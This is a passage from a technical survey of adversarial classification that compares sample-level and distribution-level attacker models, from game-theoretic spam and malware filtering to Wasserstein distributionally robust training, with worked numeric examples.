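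In the one-dimensional example (legitimate scores from $-11$ to $-1$, malicious ones from 0 to 10), a uniform $q$ between $-11$ and 10 determines where the boundary lies in the gap between $-1$ and 0. No legitimate score falls in the gap, so any $\pi$ above zero is enough to flag everything there, and the boundary moves to $-1$. With $\tau=1$ it stops there, because below $-1$ the legitimate density of $1/10$ exceeds the attack density of $1/21$.

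Biggio and colleagues tried their method on biometric identity verification and spam filtering. Biometrics suits the model well. For example, a door might open on the combined evidence of a fingerprint and a face, each with a match score between 0 and 1. Someone's fingerprint score has density 5 among genuine users and 0.005 among impostors, which favors a genuine user by 1,000 to 1. Their face score favors an impostor by 100 to 1. If the two scores are independent within each class, together they favor a genuine user by 10 to 1, and the door opens.

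If one impostor in ten wears a fake fingerprint, and fakes produce any score with equal probability, the density of this fingerprint score among impostors rises to $0.9\times 0.005 + 0.1\times 1 = 0.1045$. The fingerprint now favors a genuine user by only 48 to 1, so the face outweighs it and the door stays shut. The model in effect limits how much evidence a trait can provide if it can be faked. A more pessimistic defender could assume that a fake scores exactly like the real finger, which researchers later tested with actual fakes. Biggio and colleagues cover several traits by giving each its own hidden variable, and these variables may depend on one another if attackers tend to fake traits together.

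A uniform distribution is much less useful for text. If the features are the presence or absence of 10,000 words, a message drawn uniformly contains about 5,000 of them, which no real email does. The density at any realistic email is so small that the second term vanishes. Biggio and colleagues obtain a better $q$ by simulating attacks. They alter each spam email in the way that lowers its score most, within a maximum number of changed words, and draw from the results. They use these samples to evaluate classifiers, but the samples could also supply $q$ for training.

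The hidden-variable model is very flexible because $q$ can summarise any attack that somebody can simulate. A rule about individual changes, such as the one for PDF keyword counts, can shape $q$, but the classifier cannot apply it to a particular file. The attack distribution is also fixed before training, so if the simulation relies on a filter's weights, retraining the filter makes the simulated attacks outdated.

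### Shifting the whole malicious class

Game-theoretic models let the malicious distribution respond to the classifier. In the game that Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, describe, the attacker moves first and chooses one transformation $T$ for the entire malicious class. The defender observes the transformed data and responds with the best classifier of a given type, $h_T$. (In Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game the learner moves first.) The attacker anticipates the response and chooses $T$ to maximise

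$$W(T) = \int_{\{x\,:\,h_T \text{ accepts } x\}} g(T,x)\; p_+^{T}(x)\, dx,$$

where $p_+^T$ is the malicious density after the transformation and $g$ is the profit from an object that gets through. In the simplest version the profit is 1 for an unchanged object and falls by $a$ for every unit of distance moved, until it reaches zero.

The first example from Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues has a single feature. Legitimate values are Gaussian with mean 5 and variance 0.64, and malicious ones, 35% of the total, have mean 1 and variance 0.36. Without an attack, the best classifier misclassifies 0.2% of objects. The attacker can multiply all malicious values by the same number. Multiplying by 4 gives the malicious class a mean of 4 and a variance of 5.76. Even the best classifier for this new distribution accepts about 45% of malicious objects and rejects about 5% of legitimate ones, an overall error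 of 19%. Small penalties hardly changed the attacker's choice. The error began to fall sharply only once the penalty parameter $a$ reached about 0.2, by which point the attacker's gain was already close to zero.

Multiplying by 4 moves an object at 1.25 to 5, the middle of the legitimate class, but moves an object at 2 to 8, where the classifier detects it again. An attacker who could transform each object separately would move both to 5. Requiring one transformation for the whole class can therefore understate the strength of a real attacker who tailors each sample.

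In another example, a suspicious word appears in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, and 80% of all messages are spam. The attacker disguises the word with probability $T$ wherever it occurs in spam. The table compares the outcome without an attack with the equilibrium when blocking a legitimate email is three or six times as bad as letting a spam message through.

| | No attack | Equilibrium, three times as bad | Equilibrium, six times as bad |
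|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $T$ of disguising the word | 0 | 19/32 | 13/16 |
| Spam still showing the word | 80% | 32.5% | 15% |
| Spam that gets through | 20% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Legitimate mail blocked | 10% | 10% | 0% |

In the middle column, the attacker stops at 19/32 because disguising the word any more often would make it worthwhile for the defender to block all mail, and then no spam would get through. In the last column, the penalty for false alarms is so high that the defender accepts everything. The paper's main purpose is to decide which features will still be useful after attackers adapt, and predictions like these help with that decision.

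These games can take a lot of computation to solve. The defender has to train a classifier and estimate the attacker's profit for each transformation, and the paper's general search method tries hundreds of transformations at each of many stages. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues found this too slow even for their one-feature simulations, so they searched a fine grid instead. For more features, they offer a shortcut that optimises the attack on each feature separately. With two independent features, the shortcut multiplied the features by 3.6 and 2.3, while the exact solution multiplied them by 3.7 and 2.1. The shortcut predicted an error of 12.3% instead of 12.6%. With correlated features, it predicted 13.6% instead of 14.4%.

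Liu and Chawla had met the same difficulty in *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning*, noting that even linear Stackelberg games are NP-hard, which means no known efficient method solves all of them. In *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization*, Liu and Chawla (2010) make the problem easier by restricting the game to convex losses. They solve for an equilibrium that pairs classifier weights with a transformation of the data, and report that the resulting classifiers are more robust when the data change again.

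Gaussian data make the problem easier still. Farokhi (2019), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification*, lets the attacker replace each malicious sample $x$ with

$$x' = Ax + e,$$

where $A$ is a matrix and $e$ is Gaussian noise with mean $\mu_e$ and covariance $\Sigma_e$. If malicious data start with mean $\mu_+$ and covariance $\Sigma_+$, they remain Gaussian, and a linear classifier detects them with probability

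$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top(A\mu_+ + \mu_e) + b}{\sqrt{w^\top (A\Sigma_+A^\top + \Sigma_e)\,w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Once the class means and covariances are known, the training samples play no further part. The attacker minimises this probability subject to $\mathbb{E}\,\|x'-x\|^2\le\varepsilon$, averaged over malicious data. The classifier maximises it while keeping false alarms below a limit $\delta$. Farokhi turns each side's problem into a convex program whose size depends on the number of features, then alternates between the two, moving each side a shrinking fraction of the way towards its best response.

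The constraint on $\varepsilon$ caps the average squared change across samples, so some samples may move much further than others. However, the attacker cannot freely choose how far each sample moves, because the same $A$ and the same noise distribution apply to every sample.

Farokhi tested the game on a set of 70,000 medical records, imagining people with heart disease who forge their records to pass a life insurance check. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, on rescaled data, the results were as follows:

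| | Healthy people classified correctly | People with heart disease who pass as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no attack | 89.9% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary classifier, attacked | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| Equilibrium classifier, attacked | 91.3% | 63.0% |

The equilibrium classifier stops about a third of the forgeries that would otherwise succeed, but most still get through. The test also used the same attacker that the classifier was designed to counter. The records include gender, smoking and drinking, which are not Gaussian, and the model allows an attacker to change someone's gender by a fraction. The model cannot include a rule that certain entries must stay fixed or can change only from one valid value to another.

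### Knowing only the mean and the covariance

Farokhi's formula assumes Gaussian data. The minimax probability machine, from Lanckriet, El Ghaoui, Bhattacharyya and Jordan's *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (2002), drops this assumption. It is the linear classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate over an uncertainty set containing every distribution with given class means $\mu_+,\mu_-$ and covariances $\Sigma_+,\Sigma_-$. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues treat such minimax solutions as the zero-sum special case of their own framework.

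The error bound comes from a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality. Let $s=w^\top x+b$ be the score of a malicious sample, with mean $m=w^\top\mu_++b>0$ and variance $v=w^\top\Sigma_+w$. The classifier misses the sample when $s$ falls below 0. For any $t\ge 0$, a score of 0 or less makes $(m-s+t)^2$ at least $(m+t)^2$, so Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(s\le 0)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(m-s+t)^2}{(m+t)^2}\ =\ \frac{v+t^2}{(m+t)^2}.$$

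The right-hand side is smallest at $t=v/m$, where it equals

$$\frac{v}{v+m^2}.$$

No better bound is possible. A distribution that puts probability $v/(v+m^2)$ on a score of 0 and the rest on $m+v/m$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and it meets the bound with equality. Moving the lower point slightly below the boundary turns the samples there into misses.

To keep the worst-case error at or below $1/(1+\kappa^2)$, the mean score must therefore lie at least $\kappa$ standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary. The same argument applies to legitimate samples, which gives two conditions:

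$$w^\top\mu_+ + b\ \ge\ \kappa\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_+w},\qquad -(w^\top\mu_- + b)\ \ge\ \kappa\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_-w}.$$

Adding them removes $b$:

$$w^\top(\mu_+-\mu_-)\ \ge\ \kappa\left(\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_+w}+\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_-w}\right).$$

The learner wants the largest possible $\kappa$. Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant changes both sides equally, so the left-hand side can be set to 1, and the problem becomes

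$$\min_{w}\ \bigl\|\Sigma_+^{1/2}w\bigr\| + \bigl\|\Sigma_-^{1/2}w\bigr\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top(\mu_+-\mu_-)=1.$$

This is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle well. The best $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the minimum, and $b$ follows from either of the two conditions, since both hold with equality. The program has one variable per feature and a couple of auxiliary ones for the norms. More training samples improve the estimates of the means and covariances without enlarging the program. More features are harder to handle. With the 206,908-word vocabulary of the inbox experiment by Globerson, Teo and colleagues, a full covariance matrix would have about 43 billion entries.

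In the one-dimensional example, the class means are $-6$ and 5, and both standard deviations are about 2.89. This gives $\kappa=11/(2\times 2.89)\approx 1.91$, a boundary at $-0.5$ (the same as the SVM's) and a worst-case error of 21.6%. The actual classes don't overlap, but other distributions with the same means and variances could put up to 21.6% of each class on the wrong side.

For secure learning there is a more serious problem than this pessimism. If a spammer lowers every malicious score by 2, the malicious mean falls from 5 to 3 and the drifted distribution is no longer in the uncertainty set. The machine guards against strange distributions that no attacker may ever produce, but its guarantee doesn't cover the simplest attack of all. The defender can repair this by allowing the malicious mean to vary too. If it may fall to 3, the boundary moves to $-1.5$, halfway between $-6$ and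 3, and the worst-case error rises to 29.2%. In the earlier table, an attacker with a per-sample budget of 2 got only 5% of malicious samples past this boundary, with 5% false alarms. (Wasserstein sets, which limit the cost of moving probability mass, cover shifts of the mean as well as changes of shape.)

Means and covariances also leave out most of what a defender might know about the application. For example, an uncertainty set built from them includes distributions that allow fractional or negative word counts.

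### Putting probabilities on the attacker's choices

All the games above require the defender to know what the attacker wants. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, consider this unrealistic in security, where opponents hide their aims, and criticise the game of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues for assuming it. Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible goals and beliefs.

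When a classifier receives a sample $x'$, the sample may be an unchanged legitimate one or the altered version of some malicious original. Let $\mathcal{X}'$ be the set of originals that an attacker could have turned into $x'$, including $x'$ itself, and let $p(x\to x')$ be the defender's probability that an attacker holding $x$ would do so. If both errors are equally bad, the classifier flags $x'$ when

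$$P(y=+1)\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}'} p(x\to x')\;p_+(x)\ >\ P(y=-1)\;p_-(x').$$

The sum on the left is a discrete version of Russu's formula for the drifted distribution, and the classifier evaluates it for each sample it receives.

Suppose that spam and legitimate emails are equally common, and a classifier receives an email without the word "pills". Exactly these features appear in 2% of legitimate emails and 0.5% of spam emails, and another 3% of spam differs only in containing "pills". Without an attacker, the classifier accepts the email because 2% exceeds 0.5%. If the defender believes that spammers delete "pills" from such messages 60% of the time and leave other spam unchanged, the estimated share of spam with these features rises to $0.5\%+0.6\times 3\%=2.3\%$, and the classifier flags the email. The decision changes at a deletion probability of 50%. A defender who knew the attacker's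 goals and beliefs exactly would use a probability of either 0 or 1.

Naveiro and colleagues estimate $p(x\to x')$ by simulating the attacker. They draw the attacker's preferences and beliefs at random many times and, for each draw, find the attack on $x$ that such an attacker would most prefer. The estimate is the share of draws in which that attack produces $x'$.

The method therefore combines distribution-level and sample-level assumptions. The uncertainty concerns a distribution of possible attackers and the decision rule compares two distributions, but each simulated attack changes one particular sample. As with $\Omega(x)$, the defender can rule out impossible changes, here through the list of attacks available for each $x$. However, the computation grows with the number of possible originals for each observed sample. If an attacker can flip up to four of 76 binary features, one observed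 file has about 1.4 million possible originals.

In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) avoid going through the whole list. They draw a sample from the clean data, let a simulated attacker change it if it is malicious, and keep the original only if the result is close enough to the observed $x'$. They then average an ordinary classifier's predictions over the kept originals to reach the final decision. The classifier no longer has to be generative, and it can distinguish more than two classes. With many features, though, close matches become rare, so the method has to compare summaries instead of whole samples. For large problems with differentiable classifiers, Gallego and colleagues simulate the attacks during training, making the method similar to adversarial training.

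A classifier that uses 76 features to sort programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software illustrates the threat. Without a defence, its accuracy was 69% on unchanged programs, 53% when the attacker could disguise one feature, and 42% when the attacker could disguise four.

Adversarial risk analysis offers no worst-case guarantee, because an attack that the defender considers very improbable barely affects the decision, however much harm it would do. The defender must also model what the attacker believes about the classifier, and a fully strategic attacker would take the defence into account. Gallego and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to a hierarchy of decision problems, and they truncate it by assuming that the attacker's beliefs are distributed around the predictions of the undefended classifier. The model also doesn't account for a budget shared across samples,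 since the simulated attacker decides about each one separately.

### Equilibrium over a sample or over a distribution

A distribution can also enter through the definition of equilibrium. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, study people who change their own features to get a better decision, such as parents who buy books because a school has noticed that pupils from homes with many books do well. One player, the Jury, publishes a classifier $f$ with values $+1$ for acceptance and $-1$ for rejection. The other, the Contestant, then moves each $x$ to

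$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{x'}\ f(x')-c(x,x'),$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so a person makes the change only if it costs less than 2. The Jury's payoff is $\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[h(x)=f(\Delta(x))\bigr]$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the whole population and $h(x)$ is the correct decision based on a person's original features.

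Hardt and colleagues define their equilibrium over the underlying distribution, and they note that the equilibrium in Brückner and Scheffer's earlier Stackelberg game is defined over the training sample. An equilibrium over the sample consists of the best classifier for $n$ particular emails and the attacker's responses on those emails, so it doesn't by itself guarantee anything about a new email. Under the distribution-level definition, the learner still sees only a sample, so Hardt and colleagues have to prove that the classifier learned from it will perform almost as well on the population as the best possible one.

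The assumption about the attacker is still sample-level in both games, because $\Delta$ gives a separate response for each $x$ and one person's purchases don't restrict another's. Defining the equilibrium over $\mathcal{D}$ changes what the learner has to prove, but not the limits on manipulation.

The proof holds for separable costs, which have the form $\max(0,\,c_2(x')-c_1(x))$. Suppose each book costs 0.02 and the school wants to accept only families who originally owned more than 200. Families are willing to buy up to 99 extra books, since 100 would cost exactly what acceptance is worth. The school can therefore set the threshold at 300, and exactly the families it wants will reach it. Spam filtering rarely gives such an exact result because legitimate senders do not respond to the filter.

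Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy when the cost function is separable, but even getting close to the optimum is NP-hard for general cost functions. Brückner and Scheffer's squared distance is not separable, so neither set of results covers the other. On review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador, Hardt and colleagues' algorithm beat an ordinary SVM even when spammers manipulated their features only a little and the assumed cost function was substantially wrong.

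## When do the two assumptions lead to the same classifier?

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that the term that keeps an ordinary SVM's weights small has the same effect as training against an attacker who must divide a single budget among all the training samples. This attacker differs from a sample-level one only in how the budget is divided.

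### A budget for each sample or one for all

Suppose the attacker can add a change $\delta_i$ to sample $i$. Let $m_i=y_i f(x_i)$ be the sample's margin, which is negative if the classifier gets the sample wrong. If the length of $\delta_i$ in some norm is at most $c$, the attacker can lower the margin by at most $c\|w\|_*$, where

$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w^\top\delta$$

is the dual norm of the weights. When $c$ caps the Euclidean length of the change, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of $w$. When each feature can change by up to $c$, it is the sum of the absolute weights.

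With a per-sample budget of $c$, every margin can fall by the full amount, and the worst-case loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \max\bigl(0,\ 1-m_i+c\|w\|_*\bigr).$$

With a shared budget, the attacker must keep $\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c$. The hinge loss of a sample never rises by more than its margin falls, so the total loss can rise by at most $c\|w\|_*$. The attacker achieves exactly this by spending the whole budget on one misclassified sample, whose loss rises one for one as its margin falls. The worst-case loss is therefore

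$$\sum_{i=1}^n \max\bigl(0,\ 1-m_i\bigr)+c\|w\|_*.$$

The norm now appears once, outside the sum, as an ordinary regularisation term.

This argument requires a sample with a margin of 1 or less. Xu and colleagues guarantee one by assuming that the training data are non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every sample right. If every margin is above 1, the attacker wastes part of the budget lowering a sample's margin to 1, and the formula overstates the damage. Some kernels, such as the Gaussian, always make the training data separable, so for them the regularised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case.

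The usual SVM penalises half the squared norm instead of the norm, but the two problems have the same solution for suitable constants. With Euclidean lengths, an SVM trained with constant $C$ withstands a total budget of $\|w\|/C$. For $C=1$, weights of length 3 and 4,000 training emails, this budget allows a total movement of 3, or less than 0.001 per email on average. The attack on Drebin that lowered detection to 60% changed two features in every malicious app, a distance of 1.4 per app, so regularisation alone was unlikely to stop it.

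### Which attacker is stronger?

The table shows the hinge loss after the worst attack for each of three samples with margins of 2.0, 0.5 and −0.2, when $c\|w\|_*=0.6$.

| | Margin 2.0 | Margin 0.5 | Margin −0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Per-sample budget, 0.6 each | 0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Shared budget, 0.6 in total | 0 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Shared budget, 1.8 in total | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

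The shared-budget attacker is weaker than the per-sample attacker when its total budget is 0.6, but stronger when its total is 1.8, the sum of the three separate budgets. The per-sample attacker achieves nothing with the 0.6 available for the first sample, because the margin stays above 1, and it can't transfer that budget to another sample.

A shared total of 1.2 would give the per-sample loss of 2.9, because two of the three samples contribute. Other weights might change how many samples contribute, so a shared budget that gives the per-sample loss for one classifier usually won't for the next. The two losses match exactly across classifiers only where every margin is at most 1, as when the classes overlap heavily. There, a per-sample budget of $c$ and a shared budget of $nc$ give the same loss.

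Xu and colleagues consider per-sample budgets overly conservative because they allow every sample to change in the worst way at once. This is probably right for measurement noise. They cite earlier experiments by Trafalis and Gilbert, in which an ordinary regularised classifier often did better than a per-sample robust one when the disturbance was not adversarial. A spammer who edits one message, however, can still edit the next, so a shared budget for spam would need its own justification, such as limited human labour for rewriting messages.

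A shared budget is convenient when the defender is unsure of its size. The penalty is proportional to $c$, so a defender with a probability distribution over $c$ can use its mean. With per-sample budgets, $c$ is inside the hinge, and using the mean can understate the expected loss.

### If only malicious samples move

Xu and colleagues let samples of both classes move. If only malicious samples can move, $c\|w\|_*$ appears only in the hinge terms of the malicious samples in the per-sample formula.

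The shared formula now requires a malicious sample with a margin of at most 1. Non-separability doesn't guarantee one, since all the misclassified samples may be legitimate, but the regularised classifier is still optimal. If every malicious margin is above 1, the defender can lower $b$ until the smallest is exactly 1. This may let the attacker add more loss, but it lowers the loss on misclassified legitimate samples by at least as much. The defender can therefore find an optimal classifier among those for which the formula is exact.

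The original theorem also requires the set of allowed changes to be symmetric, because the attacker wants to lower the scores of malicious samples and raise those of legitimate ones. If the attacker changes only malicious samples, the set need not be symmetric, and the penalty can reflect one-sided limits on the changes. For example, if an attacker can add words to spam but not delete them, the penalty depends only on the negative weights.

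The penalty depends only on $w$, so it can't represent limits on the attacker that differ from sample to sample. For example, a spammer can delete "pills" only from messages that contain it. Much of the application knowledge that makes sample-level assumptions attractive is about such limits.

For linear classifiers, the sample-level assumption doesn't seem to require more data. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, studied the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is and determines how many samples suffice for learning. The VC dimension of linear classifiers on $d$ features is $d+1$, and it stays $d+1$ when an attacker can move each sample within a norm ball. Cullina and colleagues also constructed other families whose VC dimension becomes arbitrarily larger or smaller under attack.

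### Distributions within a given distance

The shared budget above still describes changes to particular training samples. To state the same idea for distributions, one needs a distance between them. The Wasserstein distance measures the least cost of moving probability mass to turn one distribution $P$ into another, $Q$. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much mass goes from each point $z$ to each point $z'$. If $d(z,z')$ is the distance between the points, the Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is

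$$W_p(P,Q)=\Bigl(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\bigl[d(z,z')^p\bigr]\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

Order 1 gives the average distance moved, order 2 gives the root mean square, and order $\infty$ gives the largest distance any of the mass has to move. A Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ contains every $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q)\le r$, and a defender can use this ball as an uncertainty set.

The defender can forbid a move by making its cost infinite. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses infinite costs to rule out label changes, and they can also confine an attack to a small region of an image. A defender could also use them to keep all legitimate samples fixed or to forbid any decrease in a PDF keyword count.

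The ball of order $\infty$ reproduces the per-sample attacker exactly. Suppose the attacker moves every sample to its worst position within a distance $r$. No mass has moved further than $r$, so the resulting distribution is in the ball. Conversely, any distribution in the ball has a plan that moves no mass further than $r$, so the loss at each destination is at most the worst loss within $r$ of the starting point. Averaging over the plan gives

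$$\max_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(z)]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Bigl[\max_{d(z,z')\le r}\ell(z')\Bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the objective of adversarial training, as the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) lists six papers that make this connection.

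This is consistent with the earlier example, in which an attacker changed every malicious score $x$ to $8-x$. Some samples moved by 12, but this can't be determined from the drifted distribution or the Wasserstein distance. That distance is 2, because moving every score down by 2 gives the same distribution with less movement on average. The loss depends only on where the samples end up, so an attacker with a per-sample budget of 2 could have done just as much damage. The distribution-level uncertainty set can therefore leave out the actual moves, as long as its distance $d$ includes the sample-level information about which moves are possible and how far they go.

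### Finite orders and shared budgets

Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, showed what the finite orders mean. Up to a small error, the worst distribution in a ball of order $p$ around $n$ training samples comes from moving each $x_i$ to some $x_i'$ subject to

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d(x_i,x_i')^p\le r^p.$$

The error arises because the exact worst case may split one sample between two destinations, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The distribution-level attacker has a budget shared across all samples. Moving every sample by at most $r$ stays within that budget, so at the same radius this attacker is at least as strong as the per-sample one.

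In the one-dimensional example, malicious scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and only malicious samples move. With the boundary at −1, a sample at $x$ has to move by $x+1$. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that an attacker who wants as many misclassifications as possible should move the nearest samples first. If the attacker moves all samples up to $u$, the average movement is

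$$\int_0^u\frac{x+1}{10}\,dx=\frac{u^2/2+u}{10}.$$

Setting this equal to 2 gives $u=\sqrt{41}-1\approx5.4$, so about 54% of malicious samples evade, compared with 10% under a per-sample cap of 2. At the same radius, the share is 39% for order 2 and 22% for order 7, and it falls towards 10% as the order increases.

Such different predictions don't necessarily lead to different classifiers. Suppose that both classes are equally common and the defender minimises the weighted sum of evasions and false alarms:

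| Attacker | Evasion at boundary −1 | Best boundary if both errors are equally serious | Best boundary if evasion is twice as serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 for every sample | 10% | −1 (anything down to −2 is as good) | −2 |
| At most 2 on average | 54% | −1 | −3.65 |
| At most 0.15 on average | 10% | −1 | −1 |

When false alarms and evasions are equally serious, all three attackers lead to a boundary at −1, because moving it further adds at least one false alarm for every evasion it prevents. When evasion is twice as serious, each attacker leads to a different classifier. For the last attacker, an average budget of 0.15 has exactly the same effect as the per-sample cap when the boundary is at −1. At −2, no attacks succeed under the cap, but 6.5% still succeed under the average budget.

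Ho-Nguyen and Wright also found that, on separable data, a small enough distribution-level budget leads to the maximum-margin classifier, the one an SVM finds when it allows no training errors. Let $\eta$ be the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified sample. When the average budget $r$ is too small to push even one whole training sample across the boundary, the worst-case error rate is the ordinary error rate plus $r/\eta$. For a small enough budget, the best classifier therefore makes as few training errors as possible and, among classifiers that do, has the widest margin.

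### From one attacker to the other in regression

Linear regression with squared loss has a formula that covers the whole range. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, proved that for every order from 2 to $\infty$, the worst-case loss is

$$\max_{t}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(|x_i^\top w-y_i|+t_i\|w\|_*\bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge0,\quad \Bigl(\tfrac1n\sum_i t_i^p\Bigr)^{1/p}\le r,$$

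where $t_i$ is the budget that the attacker assigns to sample $i$. At order $\infty$, every sample gets the full $r$. At order 2, the loss becomes

$$\Bigl(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i(x_i^\top w-y_i)^2}+r\|w\|_*\Bigr)^2,$$

which is the objective of a known regularisation method, the square-root Lasso, when the attacker's changes have a cap on each feature. (Below order 2 the worst case is infinite, because the squared loss grows faster than the cost of moving a sample.)

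If two samples have errors of 3 and 1 and $r\|w\|_*=1$, the per-sample attacker raises the errors to 4 and 2, for an average squared loss of 10. The order-2 attacker moves the first sample three times as far as the second, which raises the average to about 10.5.

Stefansson and colleagues found that all these attackers lead to the same weights in two situations. When the radius is very small and the model has more parameters than samples, the best solution is the smallest set of weights that fits the data exactly. When the radius is very large, the best weights are all zero. For radii in between, the solutions can differ, but as $n$ grows, the bounds on their errors on the training inputs shrink at the same rate.

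Classification has a similar formula. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* covers the hinge loss raised to the power $p$ with a ball of the same order. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) gives the worst case as

$$\Bigl(\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[\max(0,1-m)^p]\bigr)^{1/p}+r\|w\|_*\Bigr)^p.$$

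At order 1, this is the ordinary hinge loss plus a norm penalty, as in the theorem of Xu and colleagues, except that the budget is an average $r$ rather than the total $c=nr$.

### A price on movement

Maximising over all distributions in a ball looks much harder than maximising over changes to each sample. Duality turns it into almost the same problem. Take order 1, any plan with an average cost of at most $r$, and any price $\gamma\ge0$ per unit of distance. Since the plan stays within budget, $r-\mathbb{E}[d(z,z')]$ is not negative, and

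$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[\ell(z')]&\le\mathbb{E}[\ell(z')]+\gamma\bigl(r-\mathbb{E}[d(z,z')]\bigr)\\&\le\gamma r+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Bigl[\max_{z'}\bigl(\ell(z')-\gamma d(z,z')\bigr)\Bigr].\end{aligned}$$

Every price gives an upper bound on the attacker's success. Under mild conditions, the lowest of these bounds is exact:

$$\max_{W_1(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Bigl\{\gamma r+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Bigl[\max_{z'}\bigl(\ell(z')-\gamma d(z,z')\bigr)\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

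For other finite orders, $d^p$ and $r^p$ replace $d$ and $r$. The samples interact only through $\gamma$, so once $\gamma$ is fixed, each sample has its own inner problem. That problem penalizes distance instead of capping it, and the computation resembles ordinary adversarial training.

With the hinge loss, fixed labels and features that can take any value, moving a sample by a distance $t$ in the inner problem raises its loss by at most $t\|w\|_*$ and incurs a penalty of $\gamma t$. If $\gamma$ is below $\|w\|_*$, the attacker can gain without limit by moving the sample further. If $\gamma$ is at least $\|w\|_*$, the attacker does best by not moving the sample. The lowest bound is therefore at $\gamma=\|w\|_*$, which gives the average hinge loss plus $r\|w\|_*$.

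This derivation doesn't need the data to be non-separable, because a distribution-level attacker can split a sample. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) constructs such an attack for regression, in which a small fraction of one sample moves very far while everything else stays in place. With the hinge loss, a smaller fraction uses less of the attacker's budget to bring its margin down to 1. The regularised SVM is therefore exactly robust against a set of attacks that includes some impossible ones, such as a spammer sending a thousandth of an email with word counts in the millions. On non-separable data, however, moving a single whole sample does equal damage.

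In the one-dimensional example, getting one sample past the filter is worth 1, so the attacker moves every sample within $1/\gamma$ of the boundary. With the boundary at −1, an average budget of 2 gives $\gamma$ of about 0.156, so the attacker moves samples up to 6.4 from the boundary. A per-sample cap of 6.4 would let through the same 54%. If the boundary moves to −2, the maximum distance under the average budget grows to 6.6, while the per-sample cap stays at 6.4.

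### The same choice for neural networks

Sinha and colleagues avoid searching for the right price by fixing $\gamma$ in advance. They train on

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z)=\max_{z'}\bigl\{\ell(\theta;z')-\gamma\, d(z,z')\bigr\},$$

where $d$ is now a cost such as half the squared distance. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most $L$ and $\gamma$ is larger than $L$, the inner problem has a single peak, which gradient steps find quickly. A high price means that samples move only a little, so this guarantee covers moderate robustness. It also needs a smooth network. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which has a kink, finding the worst change is NP-hard.

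The same duality provides a certificate after training. For any radius $r$, $\gamma r$ plus the average of $\phi_\gamma$ bounds the worst-case loss around the training data, and the bound is tight when $r$ equals the average transport cost of the attacks found in training. But the defender learns this radius only after training. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed $\gamma$ may be optimal for some radius but not close to optimal for the one the defender wanted. In one dimension, $\gamma = 0.156$ corresponds to a radius of 2 when the boundary is at −1, but 1.85 when it is at −2.

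Staib and Jegelka keep the budget instead. Their algorithm stores a budget for each training sample, the distance it may move, and starts every budget at $r$. For each batch, it adds up the samples' budgets according to the order $p$ and lets the attacker divide the total among them again. In their experiments, as $p$ increased, the budgets clustered around the common value that a per-sample attacker would use.

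For small budgets, one can see directly when the two attackers coincide. Let $g(z)$ be the dual norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how sensitive the loss on $z$ is to small changes. To first order, the increases in the average loss are

$$\text{per sample: } r\,\mathbb{E}[g(z)],\qquad\text{order 2: } r\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g(z)^2]}.$$

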